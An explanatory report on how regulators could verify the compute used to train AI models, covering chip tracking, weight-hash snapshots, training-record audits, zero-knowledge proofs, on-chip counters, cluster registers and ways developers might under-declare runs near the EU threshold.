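Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for governments to find large training runs that break agreed rules. (Chinchilla was a language model that DeepMind presented in 2022.) The scheme has six steps:

1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory to their owners, so that nobody can secretly collect enough of them for a large run.
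2. Firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights (its parameters) from the chip's memory.
3. The chip calculates a hash of the snapshot, which is a short code that would come out differently if even one weight changed. It stores the hash or sends it to a server that the inspector trusts.
4. The developer keeps a training record for each run, with the data, code, settings and checkpoints (copies of the whole model saved at intervals).
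5. An inspector picks some chips at random, reads their hashes and asks the developer which recorded run produced each one.
6. The inspector tests whether the record is genuine.

A hash that matches no record would reveal an undeclared run. If the hash matches, the inspector can put the record's parameter and token counts into the design-based formula. The developer can't substitute the record of a smaller model, because that model's weights would have different hashes.

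Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a developer has 20,000 H100s and secretly uses 4,000 of them for a run of 10^25 FLOP, which takes 73 days at 40 per cent utilisation. If every chip saves at least one snapshot in that time, a randomly chosen chip has a 20 per cent chance of holding evidence of the run. The chance of missing the run after inspecting n chips is 0.8^n, or about 4 per cent for 14 chips.

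The larger the run's share of all chips, the fewer the inspector has to check. If the 4,000 chips were among a million in a country, the inspector would have to check about 750 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the run. If the run used 40,000 of the million, about 74 would be enough.

The scheme fails if the developer's 4,000 chips are missing from the list the inspector samples, so it begins with chip tracking. It is much better at finding hidden runs than small understatements. Shavit guarantees detection only for runs at least twice the threshold, so a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could escape a check designed around the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

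### Testing whether the record is genuine

A developer could invent a training record to fit a false figure. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud devised tests to detect such records and tried them mainly on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a small language model.

The developer has to derive the model's random starting weights and the order of its training data from a hash of the dataset. Changing a single document would change both, so it is very hard to construct a different dataset that appears to produce the same final model.

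The inspector then looks for signs of memorisation. For a while after training on a text, a model predicts that text better than comparable text it has not seen. Only genuine checkpoints show this pattern for the data just processed. The inspector needs to test only about 1 per cent of the data. If something looks wrong, the inspector can repeat that part of the training and compare the resulting weights, allowing for small random differences between chips.

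Choi and colleagues estimate that verification, excluding the repeated training, takes about 1.3 per cent of the original compute. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, that is about 91,000 H100-hours, or roughly $180,000 at $2 an hour.

A developer that understates its token count has trained on data that is missing from the record. The memorisation test can't detect this data because the inspector doesn't have it, but repeating the training can reveal that something is missing. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues divided a run into 18 segments and added 50 per cent more data to one of them. The extra data made up about 2.7 per cent of the total. The weights changed by a suspiciously large amount over that segment, and retraining it confirmed the mismatch. Leaving out 2.7 per cent would turn 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP into 9.9 × 10^24, so the method might expose under-declaration for a model just above the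 EU threshold. But Choi and colleagues warn that it would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments.

The rule about starting weights would have helped in the previous section's worked audit, where the developer left out an "architecture test" whose parameters it had reused. To produce a record that began from the required random weights, the developer would have had to include the test.

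The tests don't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data during training, so the developer can't fix the order of that data in advance. They also don't show how much compute went into generating synthetic data. For the 90-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, a perfect training record would support a figure of 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP but leave out the 6 × 10^24 FLOP that the developer spent generating private data.

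### Zero-knowledge proofs

The inspector in these tests has to see the developer's data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid that, because it can show that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it. The developer first commits to its data and weights by handing over a short code, similar to a hash, that prevents later changes. The developer then writes the calculation as a large set of equations and produces a proof that the hidden numbers satisfy them.

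According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a proof takes seconds at most to check but is slow to produce. It has to account for every intermediate value, and it uses a form of whole-number arithmetic that AI chips handle badly instead of the short number formats they handle quickly. A proof of one fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and it can run on a single chip only because the software works through the model one layer at a time.

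The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is harder to prove than a single answer from a model because training is long and often random, and each step depends on earlier ones. Early work dealt with very small models. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes a system that took 16.7 seconds to prove 1.5 seconds of training on handwritten digits. More recent prototypes, such as those in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), handle language models, but each proves only part of what a regulator would need.

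| Test | What the proof covers | Proving time | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen, cited by Liang and colleagues | One training step of an image model | About 15 minutes | Whether the method is practical for large language models |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One fine-tuning step on declared data | 17 to 31 seconds | How much compute the original model took |
| VeriLoRA, cited by Xia and colleagues | One fine-tuning step of a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes | How much compute the original model took |
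| Liang and colleagues | How well a finished model predicts text chosen by an auditor | 131 seconds for the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model | How the developer trained the model |

At 17 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps of fine-tuning takes about 47 hours, and a laptop can check the final proof in under a fifth of a second. That is practical for a small fine-tuning job, but Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long to prove a step as to run it. At that ratio, a run of 10^25 FLOP that needs $14 million of chip time would need another $14 billion for the proof. The overhead would probably be higher for pre-training, because these prototypes train only a small set of added parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* estimates that this makes the proof about ten times smaller than one for updating the whole model.

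Liang and colleagues avoid the overhead of proving how the developer trained the model by proving how it performs instead. The auditor reveals the test text only after the developer has committed to the weights, so the developer can't tune the model to the test. This proof could support a capability threshold, but it doesn't show how much compute the developer used, since an efficient developer might get the same score with half the FLOP.

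### Which mechanisms are ready

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms into seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement, and rates how close each is to being used.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' records, power meters for whole sites, physical inspections, export controls, laws that require reporting |
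| Near term | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registers, software that checks a chip's location |
| Needs research and development | Operation counters that resist tampering, proofs of training, secure reports on what a chip is running, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties approve them cryptographically |

Most mechanisms that can be deployed now show who has chips and roughly how heavily those chips are used. Mechanisms that could show how many operations went into training one model need more research. This helps explain why all three regimes that Ansari compared rely on self-reported figures.

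Even a deployable mechanism may be less useful than its rating suggests. Software that classifies workloads from their power use, network traffic and similar signals has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. But nobody has systematically tested it against a developer that disguises its work, and recognising a training run is much easier than measuring its compute.

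The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and chip makers may be further ahead than they have disclosed. Ansari cites an estimate that new on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. Ansari concludes that governments should pay for the research before passing laws that depend on it.

### Counting operations on the chip

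The H100 already has counters that record its floating-point operations, memory use and power draw. They would be the cheapest starting point, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through the firmware.

New chips could contain many small security circuits, each tracking how much computation the chip is still allowed to do. One design uses about 40,000 transistors per circuit. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

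Knowing the total computation on each chip still doesn't give the total for each model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting a separate "guarantee processor" next to each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Whenever a chip passes on an intermediate result, its guarantee processor attaches a receipt for the computation that produced it. Anyone with the receipts can trace a finished model back to its random starting weights and add up the operations, counting shared work only once.

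*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80 per cent of its data centre for serving customers when the whole site is training one model. The receipts would show which chips contributed to that model. The system would also log a hash and the amount of any data from outside, so that the developer couldn't hide computation by doing it elsewhere and importing the result. The log would take up about 30 megabytes for a million sources. According to Ansari, as of April 2026 nobody had manufactured this design or the one with many small circuits, or tested either against physical attack.

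An accurate counter can still give the wrong legal figure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared as 10^25 FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because of recomputation. Under the EU guidelines, the lower figure could be correct.

Receipts could undercount the compute used to generate synthetic data. Private samples that the developer generates and then discards don't contribute to the final weights, so they would apparently leave no receipt there. For the 90-billion-parameter model, that omission alone would put the total below the EU threshold.

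Some proposals would use a counter to limit compute as well as measure it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that stop automatically when a run reaches its authorised number of operations. It acknowledges that a developer might get around the cap by splitting the work into separate tasks.

### Registering chips and clusters

A chip register would record each advanced chip's owner from manufacture to disposal. Governments could start with the factories, since fewer than two dozen in the world could make advanced chips in 2023. A chip could also confirm its location by answering a coded message from a server at a known place. The signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows the chip is near the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

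Governments can register clusters as well as individual chips. The 2023 US executive order required owners to report clusters equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. A treaty proposed in 2025 would set the limit at 16 H100s. A cluster of that size would take about 50 years to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation.

The limit is so low partly because developers may be able to spread training over many smaller sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that this possibility weakens rules based on cluster size. It recommends measuring clusters by memory as well as speed. A large model needs a lot of memory, and some chips have much more of it than others of similar speed, so a speed limit alone can miss a cluster that is well suited to training. The proposed memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, the combined memory of 16 H100s. A typical server with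 eight of these chips has half that, so most small research groups would not have to register.

Rahman estimates that the memory limit would raise the cost of an undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP by about half, and that the developer would need roughly five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. The extra sites would require more staff and purchases, giving people more chances to notice the run.

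For the same reason, Rahman recommends paying whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties, and the Senate has passed a bill that would apply the same scheme to illegal chip exports. Investigators could also trace spending on chips and carry out inspections at short notice. Between 2011 and 2022, the United States and Russia carried out 18 such inspections a year under their nuclear agreement.

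Rahman expects whistleblowing and a chip register with location checks to be highly effective against companies but less so against governments. Limiting internet speeds would severely burden everyone else, and monitoring internet traffic would be too easy to evade.

### Tampering, old chips and trust

A developer has its chips in its own building and could attack them with specialist equipment. Ansari argues that protection need only make cheating more expensive than complying, or leave marks that an inspector can find. Suppose a developer would save $10 million by under-declaring a run on 4,000 chips. If it had to tamper with every chip, it would come out ahead only if tampering cost less than $2,500 per chip. The argument is weaker if one firmware flaw lets the developer alter every chip at once.

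Most existing chips lack the proposed features. Rahman notes that location checks can't be added to chips that lack suitable firmware, and that a developer could combine registered chips with older untracked ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests fitting existing chips with secure modules, but retrofitting millions of chips would be a large undertaking. Registers, inspections and rewards for whistleblowers don't require new hardware, so governments could use them while the old chips remain in service.

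Developers would also have to protect their trade secrets. Shavit suggests checking training records on a neutral cluster that both the developer and inspector trust, so that the data never leaves a secure site. The inspector could otherwise hold only hashes. A hash can still reveal predictable contents, because an inspector can guess them and check whether the guess gives the same hash.

Trust is hardest to establish between rival countries. A government might suspect that foreign-made monitoring chips contain a hidden weakness, or fear that a rival controlling the chips could switch off its data centres. Publishing the design of the guarantee processor would let everyone inspect it, but they would still have to confirm that the factory had followed it.

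*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes leaving the AI chips unmodified and recording hashes of all data entering or leaving a cluster. The recording equipment would use programmable chips that the owner configures after purchase, so a saboteur at the factory couldn't know the final circuit. Nobody has built the whole system, but its components exist. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips producing 200 million tokens a second would send out about 40 gigabytes of data a second. Hashes of this traffic would help an inspector check the declared inputs and outputs, but they wouldn't reveal how many operations the cluster performed.

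The EU and California need less of this than a treaty between rivals would, because they have legal authority over the developers they regulate.

### Deciding a case near the threshold

If a developer declares 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and the regulator suspects the true figure is 1.02 × 10^25, the regulator would need a measurement accurate to about 3 per cent to distinguish the two.

| Method | Could it settle the case? | Reason |
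|---|---|---|
| Chip and cluster registers | No | They show how much a developer could compute, not how much it did |
| Power meters | Probably not | The same electricity can support different amounts of training |
| Random snapshots | Not alone | They find missing runs, and guarantee it only for large ones |
| Tested training records | Perhaps, for pre-training | They can confirm parameters and tokens, but miss small additions and synthetic-data compute |
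| Existing chip counters | Not alone | Owners may be able to alter them, and they include operations that the law excludes |
| Guarantee processors | In principle | They could trace operations to a model, but still need building and testing |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | In principle | They could confirm each declared step, but cost far too much for a large run |

More precise power measurements would help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that a few ordinary meters can cover a whole data centre, while measuring each chip separately reduces the error but may require adding a device to the power supplies of thousands of chips. The regulator would still need to know how many operations the chips performed per unit of energy, and which of those operations belonged to the model.

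Tested training records are the most realistic option for a close case today, if the developer saved its data and checkpoints and the inspector can repeat parts of the run. For a dense model trained with little reinforcement learning and no synthetic data, the records could give a good estimate of the total compute that counts under the law. If the developer generated private synthetic data, the regulator would also need logs of that work, including discarded samples.
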